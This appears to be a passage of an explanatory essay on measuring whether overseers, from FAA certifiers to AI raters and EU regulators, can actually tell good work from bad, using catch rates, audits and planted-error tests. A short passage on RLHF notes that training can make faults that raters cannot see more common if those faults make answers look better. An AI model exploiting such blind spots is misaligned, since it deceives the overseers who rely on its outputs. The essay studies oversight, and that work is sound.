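# How to check whether overseers understand what they oversee

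## What a competent overseer can do, and how to score it

An overseer is a person or body whose duty is to accept, reject or correct what someone else has done. Regulators oversee companies, boards oversee managers, and oversight is most of the job for inspectors and auditors. Overseers usually know less about the work than the people who produced it, who were often chosen for that knowledge. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made this old problem worse. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that developers build many AI systems to improve on the decisions of human experts, and the same experts then end up overseeing the systems.

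Suppose a regulator must decide whether hospitals may use an AI tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. Its staff know the law and can follow a clinical trial, but none of them can read a scan. Once the tool is on the market, a hospital board must decide which patients to use it on. (*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar committee as an example, which limits the tool to certain groups of patients.) Most of the board's members could not find a small bleed on a scan either.

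The third overseer is a real group of raters, people paid to judge AI outputs for training or evaluation. These contractors rated answers from Google's Gemini, and could at one time skip a question far outside their knowledge, such as a niche one about cardiology. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*, drawing on reporting by TechCrunch, states that in December 2024 the outsourcing company GlobalLogic told its contractors that Google no longer allowed them to skip such questions. Android Authority gave the new instruction as "rate the parts of the prompt you understand."

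Ratings matter because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses them to train models. Raters compare or score a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs the second model scores highly. Training therefore does not discourage a fault that raters cannot see, and can make it more common if it makes answers look better.

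Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as Langer, Lazar and Baum summarise it, requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to understand the systems' capacities and limits, interpret outputs correctly and override them when necessary. They add that the standards for testing compliance were still being developed when they wrote. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), cautions that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself improve outcomes. Someone therefore has to test how well the human oversees the system.

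A competent overseer can tell acceptable work from unacceptable work in the domain they oversee, whether or not they could do the work themselves. Competence is different from the power to act on that judgment. Gaube and colleagues separate monitoring, which is noticing that something is wrong, from intervention, which also takes authority and a workable way to act. A board that spots every bad scan report but cannot suspend the tool is competent but lacks the power to intervene.

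Overseeing a system also differs from doing its job, and people easily confuse the two. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. Most began by grading all the tests themselves and comparing their marks with the system's. They soon found there were too many tests, and proposed instead to learn where the system was weak and look there for points it had wrongly awarded.

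### When checking is easier than doing

On many tasks, competent overseers often could not do the work themselves. Sudoku is the stock example, and *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) uses it. Solving a hard puzzle takes a long search, but checking a finished grid only requires inspecting the 27 rows, columns and boxes and confirming that the printed clues are still in place. Someone who has never solved a Sudoku can do this without error.

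The same paper also gives the opposite case, where checking is harder than doing the work. Writing a program may be fairly straightforward, while showing that it contains no security holes can take a full audit or an exhaustive mathematical proof. This is because the checker has to rule out every possible attack, including those nobody has thought of yet, while the programmer needs only one version that works.

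The two cases differ in the form of the question. A Sudoku solution has to meet a short, complete list of conditions, while "no security holes" is a claim about an enormous number of situations. The number of acceptable answers also matters. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) illustrates this with graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Anyone asked for two graphs that differ in structure can choose an easy example, such as one with three lines and another with four. But a checker has to judge whatever graphs they are given, and if both are large and have equal numbers of points and lines, it may be hard to tell whether their structures differ.

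Most real work lies somewhere in between. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer must first reconstruct the author's logic. The paper argues this from experience and did not time anyone. The evidence from advanced mathematics is more encouraging. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had AI models write solutions and then check their own steps, with human annotators as the reference. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps accurately than they had written correctly. This comparison is meaningful because a model that approved all its own steps would score the same on both.

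The regulator's question about the CT tool is partly of each kind. A second scan or an operation may show whether the tool was right about one patient. But asking whether it fails badly on some group of patients nobody thought to test is much more like asking about security holes.

### Who tests the tester

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether its board can tell a good scan report from a bad one. It can have the board judge a stack of reports and count its mistakes, but only if someone already knows which reports are bad. If a senior radiologist knows, the hospital needs a reason to believe the radiologist, then the radiologist's examiners, and so on. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes the same regress for AI: if people use another AI to check AI output, someone must check that AI's work, and the chain ends with a human reviewer who has limited time.

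Testers break the chain with an answer key, a set of cases whose correct verdict they know independently of the overseer. One way to get a key is to plant errors in a piece of work. The tester then knows those errors are there, even if they understand the rest of the work no better than the overseer does. Another way is to use a mechanical check that needs no judgement. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) calls a sound proof checker, a program that tests each step of a formal proof, a "trust anchor" from which less reliable checkers can work outwards. A proof checker can only check what someone has stated formally. It can confirm that a theorem follows from its premises, but a person still has to judge whether it was the right theorem to prove.

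Otherwise the tester ends up trusting someone. That can be quite reasonable, but any mistakes go straight into the key. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a statistical procedure for deciding whether an AI judge may replace human annotators, and its reference is a modest set of annotations by humans. If the humans share a blind spot, an AI judge can pass by having it too. (How a novice can choose between experts who disagree is a separate difficulty, and a familiar one to advisory panels.)

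Answer keys can also be incomplete. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) finds that AI models have more trouble listing every acceptable answer to a problem than judging a single answer. A tester who uses a model's list as the key will mark a competent overseer wrong for accepting a sound answer that the list left out.

### Credentials, confidence and agreement

Because answer keys are scarce, institutions mostly judge overseers by their credentials, how confident they say they are, or whether several of them agree. These signs have some connection with competence but don't measure it.

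Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, ran an experiment that bears on the first two. They asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks missed. The instructions had explained that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases.

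Self-described beginners resolved 16.7% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. This trend is what one would expect, but the exact figures deserve little weight because the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people, and people can misjudge their own skill. Even the advanced group left more than two in five faults unresolved. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, though employers might look for it when hiring people to oversee them.

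Confidence was a worse indicator, averaging nearly the same whether or not participants had caught the fault. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Another self-rating was more informative. When participants said they had checked more thoroughly than usual, they had generally spent longer on the task and were more likely to have found the fault. But this held only when comparing a person's checks with each other. People who always claimed to be thorough were not measurably more thorough than others, so the rating doesn't help in choosing between candidates. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of tests for competent AI use, makes a general distinction between instruments that ask people to judge their own ability and tests whose outcomes can be scored.

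Agreement looks more objective and often helps, but it fails when judges have correlated errors: they make mistakes on the same cases, so their agreement hides the mistakes. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy, with labels from three specialist doctors as the key. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and majority votes of seven students missed even more.

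If each of three judges is right with probability r, independently of the others, their majority is right with probability r³ + 3r²(1 − r). At r = 0.7 this is 78%, so the vote helps. At r = 0.4 it is 35%, and adding more judges lowers it further. Agreement among judges is therefore useful only if we know that they are mostly right on the cases that matter.

A judge can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. 张 (2026) reported in *AI与人* that a team led from Cambridge had three AI models grade 761 undergraduate essays. When given the same essay again, the models returned almost exactly the same mark, but only about half of their marks matched the degree class that human examiners had awarded.

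### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

A tester who has an answer key can measure two rates. The catch rate is the share of wrong or unsafe outputs that the overseer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the overseer rejects. The tester needs both, because an overseer can get a perfect catch rate by rejecting everything.

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. Overseer A accepts them all, and so is right about the 900 sound answers, or 90% of the total. Overseer B rejects 60 of the 100 wrong answers (a 60% catch rate) and 90 of the 900 sound ones (a 10% false-alarm rate). B is right 60 + 810 = 870 times, or 87%. A therefore has the higher overall accuracy, even though A caught no wrong answers and accepting every answer without review would have given the same result.

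A defers, accepting answers because of their source without checking them independently. Deference is the baseline for any overseer, and it is hard to beat on overall accuracy. If p is the share of answers that are wrong, C the catch rate and F the false-alarm rate, an overseer's accuracy is pC + (1 − p)(1 − F), while pure deference has an accuracy of 1 − p. The overseer is more accurate only if C/F is greater than (1 − p)/p. If one answer in ten is wrong, the catch rate must be more than nine times the false-alarm rate. B's catch rate is six times its false-alarm rate, so B would be more accurate than A only if more than one answer in seven were wrong.

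Copying the AI's answers can be a strong baseline on real tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave a mixed set of questions to a small AI model, GPT-5-mini, and to members of the public. The model alone was right on 68.9% of the questions, and the majority human answer was right on 49.9%. The humans were right and the model wrong on only 8.9%. Choosing between the human and AI answers by how confident each was raised accuracy to 69.3%, 0.4 points above the model alone. The participants were not specialists, and they were answering questions rather than vetting answers, but paying them for accuracy alone would have rewarded them for copying the model.

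B's two rates also mix skill with caution. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes separating them with signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell wrong answers from sound ones. Response bias is the overseer's threshold, or how much evidence they want before rejecting an answer. In the standard version, sensitivity is z(C) − z(F) and the threshold is −½[z(C) + z(F)], where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. B's sensitivity is about 1.5 and B's threshold is about 0.5, which means B is somewhat reluctant to reject. An overseer who rejects answers at random has a sensitivity of zero, however many errors they happen to reject. Training might raise B's sensitivity, but a stern memo about missed errors would probably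 just lower the threshold, so B would catch more errors and also reject more sound answers.

### What changes when the system improves

If the system improves so that only 10 of its 1,000 answers are wrong, and B's rates stay the same, B catches 6 errors and rejects 99 of the 990 correct answers.

| | A, 100 wrong | B, 100 wrong | A, 10 wrong | B, 10 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 | 60 | 0 | 6 |
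| Sound answers rejected | 0 | 90 | 0 | 99 |
| Verdicts that are right | 90% | 87% | 99% | 89.7% |
| Rejections that are justified | no rejections | 40% | no rejections | 5.7% |
| Accepted answers that are wrong | 10% | 4.7% | 1% | 0.4% |

B is as skilled as before, but whoever deals with B's rejections now finds a real fault in only about one in seventeen, down from two in five. B also has to read 167 answers for each error caught, up from 17. At first B raised 1.5 false alarms for each catch, so B was useful as long as a missed error did more than 1.5 times the harm of a false alarm. After the improvement, the figure is 16.5. Missing a bleed in the brain may easily do that much more harm than a false alarm, but missing a typing error in a newsletter doesn't, so the newsletter should stop using B.

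Something similar happened at MagicSchool, a company whose AI products serve millions of teachers and students. Russell (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describes how false alarms came to dominate the flags from the company's automated evaluators, until only 0.6% were justified. The team had several runs of a judge model vote and raised a flag only if all of them failed the output. It also softened the rubrics and chose the judge model separately for each evaluator. The justified share rose to 49%, and the evaluators still caught every case in a synthetic set of egregious failures. Because that set contained only egregious failures, the result doesn't show how many milder ones the stricter rule now lets through.

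A score can include a penalty for false alarms from the start. *ReplayRCA* (2026) rates AI supervisors of other AI agents on net benefit, which includes a penalty for interruptions. Its five supervisors ranked in the same order at all four penalties tried. A and B, by contrast, swap places as the penalty for a false alarm changes.

The example probably overstates how many errors B would catch, because B's hit and false-alarm rates would probably change as errors became rarer. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, the kind of task that baggage screeners and radiologists do. When targets became rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, while their sensitivity showed no reliable change. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The pooled figure may be too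 high, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts, and results from visual search may not carry over to finding flaws in arguments. If B did react this way, and B's threshold rose from 0.5 to 1.0, B would catch 4 of the 10 errors instead of 6 and raise about 38 false alarms instead of 99. B's accuracy would rise even though B missed more of the errors. The errors that survive in a better system may well be subtler, which would also lower B's sensitivity.

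Overseers also need to be motivated to check. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, model a worker who can either check an AI system's answers or pass them on untouched, and whose employer sees only how accurate the final answers are. If the system errs with probability p and an attentive worker corrects a fraction q of the errors, the final accuracy is 1 − p(1 − q). With q at 60%, attention raises accuracy from 90% to 96% when p is 10%, but only from 99% to 99.6% when p is 1%. Because the gain is a tenth as large, a payment proportional to accuracy must grow about tenfold to keep the worker attentive. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based on accuracy alone, the necessary pay grows without limit as p approaches zero. Their model also assumes that the worker never makes a correct answer wrong. When a worker does, like B, checking can lower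 the measured accuracy, and an accuracy bonus then rewards the worker for not checking. Yin and colleagues propose paying workers for catching planted errors instead.

A better system does not necessarily need less oversight. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a review agency whose applicants start using AI and send in three times as many applications. Even if better screening halves the agency's error rate, the number of harmful approvals rises by half.

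At the far end of this progression, the system is better at the task than anyone available to check it. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let judges supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In one method, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In another, people or machines split a hard task into pieces small enough for a person to check. All of these methods depend on checking remaining easier than doing the task, and a catch rate measured on last year's system does not show whether that holds for this year's.

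## Auditing the expertise of a supervisory body

In an expertise audit, outsiders compare the skills an oversight body needs with the skills its staff have. Finding out who works there and what they have learned is easier than measuring what share of problems the whole body catches. Outsiders seldom measure that share, because they would need to know the correct decision in each case, and they usually know less about the work than the body's own staff.

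The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, has done several such audits of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. GAO cannot certify an aircraft itself, but it can check whether the FAA knows how many of its engineers understand electric motors.

### Five steps, and how far the FAA got

GAO works from its own principles for workforce planning and from the federal standards for internal control. Put in order, they give this procedure:

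1. List the skills the body needs for its task, including those it will need soon.
2. Find out how many of the staff have each skill.
3. Compare the two to find the gaps across the whole organisation.
4. Choose hiring and training that will close those gaps.
5. Repeat, because people leave and technology changes.

GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2020) audited the two largest services in the FAA's Office of Aviation Safety: Flight Standards, which employs most of the inspectors, and Aircraft Certification, which employs most of the engineers. Together the two services had about 4,760 inspectors and engineers. Between 52% and 62% of the office's inspectors and engineers would be eligible to retire by 2025, although in the past only about 7.5% had left within a year of becoming eligible.

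The office began the first step in November 2019, when it started merging its many lists of engineering skills into one. By the time of the audit, it had finished that list but had yet to produce one for inspectors. The engineers' list included data analytics, systems thinking, risk-based decision-making and communication. Officials hoped that systems thinking would help engineers deal with new technologies such as drones and 3D-printed parts. But these skills are broad enough to be useful in almost any technical agency, and an engineer could have all of them without knowing anything about a particular technology, such as batteries.

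The second step had barely begun. Managers around the country judged their own staff, and nobody combined the results. Officials also relied on job titles and training records, which GAO considered too crude to show a workforce's range of skills. A Flight Standards official explained that the service kept no inventory because it hired inspectors who already had the skills they needed. But hiring can go wrong, and the job can change. The Department of Transportation had measured skill gaps in 2016, but its assessment of aerospace engineers left out some of the skills the office later listed as critical.

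The office could not do the third step without the second. For example, it had identified advanced data analytics as a skill needed to spot safety risks, but it might not know how many of its staff lacked sufficient skill in it.

Flight Standards gave new inspectors an average of about 168 hours of online training and 448 hours of classroom training in their first year. The office evaluated individual courses but did not regularly check whether the courses together taught what the job required, so an important subject could be missing even if every course was good.

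GAO recommended that the FAA regularly assess both the skill gaps and the curriculum, and the FAA agreed. In December 2025, five years later, GAO still listed both recommendations as open. Flight Standards had reported a process for finding gaps among inspectors and planned to review the inspectors' curriculum every three years. GAO was waiting to hear what Aircraft Certification had done about the engineers.

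### Eight specialists short

A second audit, GAO's *FAA Workforce* (2021), covered the whole FAA. GAO found that the agency had identified the skills it needed but did not know how many employees had them. The FAA's 2019 interviews with managers and staff helped identify those skills but did not count the employees who had them. A departmental survey in 2020 might have provided numbers, but only 12% to 25% of the FAA staff surveyed responded.

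A response rate that low leaves the true share of engineers with a given skill very uncertain. If 20% of engineers reply and 70% of those have the skill, the true share could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the others have it, to 94%, if all of them do. GAO recommended that future assessments be quantitative and cover every mission-critical occupation, and the FAA agreed to this too.

Electric aircraft then gave the FAA a good reason to want those numbers. Many of its rules assume engines that burn fuel, so when a manufacturer submits an electric engine, the FAA may have to write "special conditions" to cover what the rules leave out. *Electric Aircraft* (GAO, 2026) gives the example of a Safran engine. The existing standards did not adequately address its high-voltage wiring, where an unintended discharge could start a fire. Reviewers of such an engine have to notice gaps in the rules as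 well as check the design against them.

Four of the seven manufacturers GAO interviewed, and one engineering services company, said the FAA's limited number of electric propulsion experts was a challenge. In July 2025, FAA officials told GAO that two certification branches, East and West, needed a total of eight more full-time specialists with the ability and experience to do this work. Officials at the branches said they had people who could assess the current projects, but might not be able to handle more. They also had to learn about the new technology on the job while keeping up with their other duties.

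By March 2026 the FAA maintained that staffing shortfalls were not affecting the progress of electric projects towards certification. It said it had hired propulsion engineers and moved experienced staff to new technologies where necessary. GAO noted that the agency had still not acted on the 2021 recommendation.

The FAA may well be right about progress. Only 23 of the 16,788 certification projects it had received since 2018, or about one in 730, involved electric propulsion, and a small team can handle a small number of projects. But the figure of eight is hard to interpret without knowing how many specialists the branches already had and how many they will need in three years, which a quantitative assessment would show.

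But both sides were talking mainly about speed. Manufacturers lose money while they wait, and have much less reason to complain about a reviewer who approves things too easily. A lack of expertise can delay a review when reviewers need time to learn or too few are available. It can also make a review faster, because a reviewer who doesn't recognise a dangerous battery design won't ask about it. The FAA's reply therefore doesn't establish how good the reviews are. The agency did show some caution by declining to let outside designees do certification work on electric projects until it had more experience with them.

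### Peer audits between countries

GAO audits agencies of its own government. In aviation and nuclear power, regulators also face audits by people from other countries.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, has run its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme since 1999. Auditors work through several hundred standard questions about a country's aviation authority and mark each answer satisfactory or not. The country's "effective implementation" score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. ICAO groups the questions under eight critical elements of oversight, one of which is qualified technical staff. For that element, auditors ask, for example, whether the authority has set minimum qualifications for its inspectors, has a training programme, and keeps records of who completed it.

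The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has reviewed national nuclear regulators through its Integrated Regulatory Review Service since 2006. A country invites a mission, and its regulator first assesses itself against the IAEA's safety standards. Among other things, these require a regulator to have enough qualified and competent staff for the facilities it regulates. A team made up mostly of senior regulators from other countries then reads the documents and interviews staff. Team members also accompany the regulator's inspectors to nuclear sites and watch them work.

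| | GAO audits of the FAA | ICAO audits | IAEA missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who audits | Congress's own auditors | ICAO's auditors, some of them lent by member states | Senior regulators from other countries, with IAEA staff |
| Who starts it | Congress, in these cases by law | ICAO, for all member states | The host country |
| Evidence about staff | Interviews, workforce plans and training records | Standard questions, with documents as proof | Self-assessment, interviews and observed inspections |
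| Result | Findings and recommendations | A percentage score, also broken down by element | Recommendations, suggestions and good practices, with no score |
| What the public sees | The full report and the status of each recommendation | Scores and any significant safety concerns | The full report, if the host agrees |

ICAO's score lets people compare countries and follow one country over time. For the scores to be comparable, though, auditors have to ask questions that work equally well in every country, and a well-kept training file earns a satisfactory mark whether or not the inspector learned much. The IAEA's reviewers come closer to assessing judgement, because an experienced inspector watching another can tell whether the other looked in the right places. However, inspectors know when they are being watched, and reviewers see only a few inspections on each mission. Reviewers may also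 be lenient with colleagues who could one day review them.

At least one peer audit has missed a serious weakness in a regulator. An IAEA team visited Japan in 2007 and reported that the country had a comprehensive legal and governmental framework for nuclear safety, though it asked for the roles of the two main safety bodies to be clarified. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, an independent commission set up by Japan's parliament found that the regulators had been less expert than the operators they supervised and had let the operators influence the rules. The IAEA team had described the framework accurately enough, but the framework depended on people who could challenge the operators. The United States likewise scored well above the world average in a 2007 ICAO audit, a decade before the FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX. Two cases are too few to establish how often peer audits miss a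 weak regulator, but they do show that a favourable result doesn't rule out serious failures of oversight.

### What the EU AI Act requires of supervisors

The European Union has written parts of the audit procedure into its AI Act. *Article 70*, as the AI Act Service Desk publishes it, requires each member state to give its national authorities enough permanently available staff with the right expertise. That expertise must include "an in-depth understanding of AI technologies" and knowledge of fields such as cybersecurity, data protection and fundamental rights. Member states must assess these competence needs every year and update them if necessary. They also had to report to the European Commission by 2 August 2025 on the authorities' money and staff, including whether these were adequate, and must do so again every two years, next in August 2027.

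This covers the list of skills and the repetition, but Article 70 doesn't define "in-depth" or prescribe a way to measure it. Each government assesses authorities it funds, and its report goes through the Commission to the European AI Board, whose members represent the same governments. The article doesn't require anyone to publish the reports. No outside body has the role of pointing out that step two is missing, as GAO does for the FAA.

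In many countries there was little to assess when the first reports fell due. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities under the AI Act. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, found in March 2026 that the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 countries. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, counted nine member states with both required types of authority on 17 June 2026. Another 12 had made partial progress, such as a draft law, and six had designated no authority.

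Later counts look better, partly because they count different things. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) maps 72 bodies in the EU and three neighbouring countries as of 1 September, and lists only about two of the 30 countries as pending or undefined. It lists a lead body for Austria, Belgium and Estonia, where the Future of Life Institute had found no appointed authority in June. The law firm CMS reaches a much larger number in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* because it counts existing regulators of products that may contain AI, including a Greek recycling agency. The Act allows these authorities to demand the source code of a high-risk system under certain conditions, but CMS suspects that most of them would struggle to interpret it.

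Even the count of nine may be too high. The Future of Life Institute counted Denmark because of a 2025 law. But the Danish newspaper B.T. reported in August, in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), that the government had not yet decided who would supervise the Act's new transparency rules. The bill meant to settle this had lapsed when Denmark held an election in March.

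Information about staff is mostly headcounts and general worries. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that a German draft law proposed 100 full-time posts for the national body. It also finds that the shortage of expertise is especially severe for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. National authorities must also deal with regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI systems under supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that the authorities will have a great deal to learn there, because they will have to apply technical, legal and fundamental-rights knowledge to the same case.

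The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models and gained its enforcement powers over them on 2 August 2026. Just before that, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the office's AI safety unit had about 40 people and that the technical expertise for enforcement was still being built. The office can also draw on outside experts and a scientific panel. These figures don't show how many of the staff could find a flaw in a developer's safety evaluation.

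### Competent people inside the organisation

The AI Act also covers overseers within the organisations that use AI, such as the hospital board with its CT tool. *Article 26*, in the AI Act Service Desk's text, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. Article 14(4) sets out what overseers must understand and requires the companies that supply the systems to make that understanding possible. Those companies must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

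The AI Act makes awareness of automation bias a goal, but a person can know about the bias and still accept a bad scan report. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal implications of naming the bias in the Act. They argue that the focus on suppliers does not adequately address the design and working conditions that cause people to over-rely on a system. For example, the hospital decides how many scans an overseer must review in an hour.

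Neither article specifies a test of competence or a pass mark. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies asked about Article 26 tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart can show who has authority, which is one of the article's requirements. But someone would still have to test the hospital's board on sample scan reports to learn whether it can tell a good one from a bad one.

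Organisations have more time to prepare than they expected. In July 2026 the EU postponed both articles through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national governance. For systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as for ranking job applicants, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, which would normally include a CT tool, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

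The same regulation softened a wider duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that people working with AI on their behalf had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to support the development of that literacy, which a company could do by offering a course, regardless of how much people learn from it.

### Why a good audit result is weak evidence

Audits of this kind mostly count inputs such as posts, qualifications, hours of training and funding. For example, a rubric in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives a country the top mark for its oversight body's resources and expertise if its policy guarantees long-term funding, mandates high-level expertise and includes plans to recruit, train and keep staff. These criteria are reasonable for comparing policies, since a body that doesn't exist yet has made no decisions to examine, but a body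 could meet all of them and still approve everything submitted to it.

Inputs such as specialist posts and training courses are more informative when they are missing. If nobody at a regulator understands batteries, it will probably miss faults in them, whereas having eight specialists only makes it possible to find them. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all regulators are competent, and that an input audit passes 95% of the competent ones and 60% of the others, because the others can also fill posts and run courses. Passing then raises the chance that a regulator is competent from 50% to 61%, while failing lowers it to 11%. An agency should therefore give more weight to a bad result than to a good one.

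The second step of the procedure adds another weakness, because most ways of finding out who has a skill depend on asking employees or their managers. Employees' confidence can be a poor guide, as it was in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Managers may do better at rating others, but they need to know the subject, and they may know less about a new technology than their staff do.

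An auditor could look at decisions instead. One way is to have outside specialists redo a sample of finished reviews without seeing the verdicts. Disagreements point to cases worth discussing, but they don't show who was right, and the specialists may share the regulator's blind spots. This also costs far more than counting training hours. Undercover tests can show whether a decision was right, because the auditor knows the correct one in advance.

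### Doing the work and talking about it

An audit can also go wrong at the first step, by listing the wrong skills. An FAA reviewer doesn't have to be able to design an electric motor, and if the FAA hired only people who could, it would compete with manufacturers for all of them. But someone who has only read a textbook will probably not keep up in a meeting with the designers. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call the level in between interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently about a field with people who work in it. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) and *Rethinking Expertise* (2007) distinguish it from contributory expertise, the ability to do the field's work.

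Collins and Evans argue that people acquire interactional expertise by spending a long time in conversation with practitioners. Reading alone isn't enough, they argue, because much of what specialists know never gets written down. A novice may not know, for instance, which published results specialists no longer believe. Collins acquired this expertise by studying gravitational-wave physicists for decades without doing any of their physics. Managers of large scientific projects and reviewers who assess work outside their own speciality also depend on it. It seems realistic to expect it of a regulator.

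Collins and Evans use the Imitation Game, a relative of Alan Turing's test for machines, to test whether someone understands a field. A judge who belongs to the field types questions to two hidden people, a practitioner and someone trying to pass as one. The judge then says which is which, or that they can't tell. After many rounds, the experimenters subtract the number of wrong identifications from the number of correct ones and divide by the total number of rounds. If judges are right in 12 of 20 rounds, wrong in 4 and can't tell in 4, the score is (12 − 4)/20 = 0.4. A score near zero means that the judges could not distinguish the pretender from the practitioner.

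In early experiments, judges with normal colour vision were mostly unable to pick out colour-blind people who pretended to have it, while judges with perfect pitch could generally pick out people who pretended to have that. This fits the theory, because colour-blind people grow up surrounded by talk about colour, but few people spend much time listening to others discuss perfect pitch. In 2006 Collins himself and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same set of questions about the physicist's field. Of nine researchers who compared the answers, seven could not tell which were the physicist's and two thought Collins's were.

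An auditor could use the game to test certification staff. A battery engineer would question an FAA reviewer and another battery engineer. FAA staff who had never worked on electric aircraft would also take the test, to show how well people do without that experience. The auditor would not need to understand batteries, and would learn much more about the reviewers' expertise than from their job titles. The FAA could repeat the test as the technology changed.

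It is less certain whether people who pass can also catch errors. Collins and Evans argue that interactional expertise is enough for many technical judgements. Philosophers who stress the role of the body in knowledge, notably Hubert Dreyfus and Evan Selinger, have objected that some understanding comes only with practice. The game can't settle this because it tests conversation. Explaining how batteries overheat is a different task from noticing, on page 300 of an application, that the proposed battery will overheat.

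Another difficulty is that regulators can pick up an industry's mistakes while acquiring interactional expertise from it. The FAA is expanding training in which its engineers work directly with applicants, which is probably the quickest way to learn how electric propulsion specialists think. But if the whole industry underestimates some kind of battery failure, a reviewer who has learned from the industry may underestimate it too, and a judge from the same industry will take the error as a sign that the reviewer knows the field.

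## Testing overseers with planted errors

Planting a description of a dangerous battery on page 300 of an application is the surest way to learn whether a reviewer would notice it. Unlike an expertise audit, this test directly measures what an overseer catches.

### How to run the test

Planted errors need to resemble those in real work. A list helps, because otherwise testers will plant whatever comes to mind. In *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, researchers put ten errors into each of five published neurology papers. They chose the errors to fit a set curriculum in statistics and research methods, and deliberately broke the guidelines for reporting each type of study.

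The faulty cases then go into the overseer's normal work, in the usual format. Similarly, *Human review*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as a way to make sure that people who review automated decisions give meaningful input. Companies hide test questions in raters' work for the same reason, and researchers plant bugs in programs to test AI systems that review code. Someone has to keep track of the planted faults and remove them before anyone acts on the work.

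Counting the planted errors an overseer catches is easy, but counting false alarms is harder. If the overseer rejects a case with no planted error, the tester doesn't know whether that case was sound. Either someone rechecks it, or the tester includes some cases already known to be sound.

The tester should also report how uncertain the result is. Suppose the hospital plants 30 false scan reports and its board catches 24 of them, or 80%. If the board's true catch rate were only 61%, it would still catch 24 or more about one time in forty. If the true rate were 92%, it would catch 24 or fewer about as often. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 61% to 92%, which means the board might miss anywhere from one in twelve false reports to four in ten. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many cases. If the board caught 96 of 120, the interval would run from roughly 72% to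 87%.

A perfect score also leaves doubt about the true miss rate. A board that misses a share m of faults will catch all n planted ones with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. With m at 5% and n at 60, that is 4.6%, so a board that catches all 60 could still have a miss rate of about 5%. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n. By that rule, a board would have to catch all of about 300 planted faults to show that it misses fewer than 1%.

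### An invented gel and three ethics boards

GAO audited the FAA through interviews and records, but it used planted work to test the boards that protect volunteers in medical trials. Before a company in the United States tests a new drug or medical device on people, an institutional review board (IRB) has to find that the risks are reasonable and that volunteers will understand them. Most boards belong to hospitals or universities, but others are independent companies that charge for reviews.

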